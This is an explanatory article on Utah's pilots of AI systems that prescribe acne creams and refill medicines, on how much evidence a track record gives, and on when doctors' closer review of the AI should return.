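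Even data from all 500 patients can't rule out rare, serious harm. If one prescription in 2,000 seriously injured someone, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such injury among 500 patients. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 prescriptions without a serious injury. Someone would also have to follow up with those patients, since a doctor reading a prescription can't see an allergic reaction that happens a week later. Nolla's weekly check-ins could provide some of this information if patients keep answering them.

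The track record provides even less evidence about hard stops, such as the rule that the AI must not treat pregnant patients. If three of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the AI turns all three away, it could still be missing up to 63% of such patients. Auditors can get better evidence by submitting hundreds of invented pregnant patients, and the state says that outside firms do stress-test the guardrails. But invented patients always give the scripted answers, while a real patient might leave out a pregnancy. A doctor reading the same form probably wouldn't notice the omission either.

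### How the list of drugs limits the harm

This uncertainty is easier to accept because Nolla's AI can prescribe only mild treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It also can't treat severe acne or patients under 18. A typical mistake should mean some weeks of irritated skin or persistent acne, and the patient can stop using the cream. If nearly all errors are like that, even a 3% error rate might be tolerable. Even with these limits, though, the AI might make a serious error, such as mistaking a skin cancer for acne and delaying its treatment.

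Doctronic's AI has an easier decision to make, but the drugs it handles are riskier. A doctor has already chosen the medicine, so the AI mainly has to check whether something has changed. But Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, warning that a patient's lab results might call for an adjustment. Missing a sign of trouble could do far more harm with a heart drug than with an acne cream. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, from Doctronic's list.

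Another change to the contract raised the requirement for leaving the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total. Now each medication group needs 250 of its own, plus the state's approval. If there were ten groups of equal size, 250 clean reviews in total would mean only 25 per group, and the error rate in any one group could still be as high as about 11%. With 250 clean reviews per group, the limit falls to 1.2%, although that many reviews would still reveal little about a rare reaction to one drug in the group.

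### Oversight that depends on risk

A track record helps overseers estimate how often an AI is wrong, but not how much harm a rare error would do or whether anyone could undo that harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act bases oversight on risk instead. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.

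Article 14 sets no general rate of checking and doesn't explicitly allow less checking for systems with a good record. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however accurate the system has been. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as deciding on public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

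The 2026 Singapore Consensus would base human oversight on risk and also relax it once a system has demonstrated its reliability. Utah's approach is closer to this than its stages alone suggest. The state says it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, so risk determines which drugs the AI may prescribe. The AI's track record then determines how many of those prescriptions doctors check. This order is sensible because 500 good decisions about acne creams are almost no evidence that an AI can prescribe isotretinoin safely.

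### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight they require. The requirement then legitimizes a flawed algorithm without correcting it, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer.

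Green would instead put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Utah's pilots involve private companies, but the objection still applies because the state is relying on doctors' review to justify relaxing its rules. Utah meets part of Green's standard by publishing the agreements, asking outside clinicians to review proposals, and now consulting a working group from the medical board. Its evidence that the reviewing doctors catch errors is weak, since careless doctors would also agree with the AI most of the time. Planting wrong recommendations could test whether the doctors catch them, as long as someone made sure that none reached a pharmacy.

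Staged review does have one advantage over the policies Green criticizes. Permanent review can become a formality, whereas Utah's first stage is a test that the AI can fail. But if the doctors don't read carefully, nearly any AI will pass and then get even less scrutiny.

In its latest proposal, the state partly accepts Green's criticism. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that Utah posted on November 24. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly wouldn't count.

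By that definition, nobody meaningfully reviews Nolla's prescriptions after the first stage. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement with the state. Patients could sue whoever controls the system, including the developer, for malpractice. This would shift some of the cost of errors from a doctor who sees one prescription in ten to the people who can fix the AI.

### When closer review should return

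When doctors stop approving each prescription beforehand, Nolla's AI moves from what *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls "human-confirmed execution" to "bounded delegated action." The paper recommends withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI's actions when the conditions that supported them no longer hold. The table compares six reasons for restoring closer review with the state's published answers. It also draws on Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

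| Reason to restore closer review | What Utah provides |
|---|---|
| A severe injury or critical system failure | Report within 24 hours, an immediate pause, and a return to doctors approving everything |
| A missed hard stop | Blocks an advance; the FAQ states no automatic return unless this counts as a critical failure |
| Agreement falls below 95% | Blocks an advance; the FAQ states no automatic return |
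| A new drug or type of patient | Outside the agreement unless all parties sign an amendment |
| A new version of the model | The FAQ names no trigger |
| Doctors miss planted errors or have too many cases | The FAQ names no trigger |

Nolla's detailed safeguards are in a proposal attached to the contract, and the proposal may add other triggers. A new model would need a signed amendment if it changed the methods described in the proposal. The state can also end any pilot at any time, but someone has to notice a problem first.

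A gradual decline would be hard to notice. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors check 100 of them, and the disagreement rate doubles from 4% to 8%. If nine disagreements in a month triggered closer review, that would happen in about 2% of months at the 4% rate but only about 41% of months at the 8% rate. Combining several months of data would make the test more sensitive but delay the response.

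Fixing an error in the AI also makes its earlier cases weaker evidence of how it will perform. One error in 500 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%, and it takes about 290 more cases without an error to bring the limit back to 0.6%. Those calculations assume that the AI stays the same, but its developers should change it after a serious error. Strictly, the new version starts with no record, though restarting the review from the first patient after every small update would discourage developers from making fixes.

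A reasonable compromise would be to run earlier patients' photos and forms through the new version and have doctors examine every case where the recommendation changes. Doctors could then briefly go back to approving all prescriptions, in case the update causes trouble with new kinds of patients. This should work fairly well for Nolla, whose AI relies on photos and structured data. Doctronic's AI talks with patients, and a new version might ask questions whose answers aren't in the old transcripts, so that version would need a longer period of full review.
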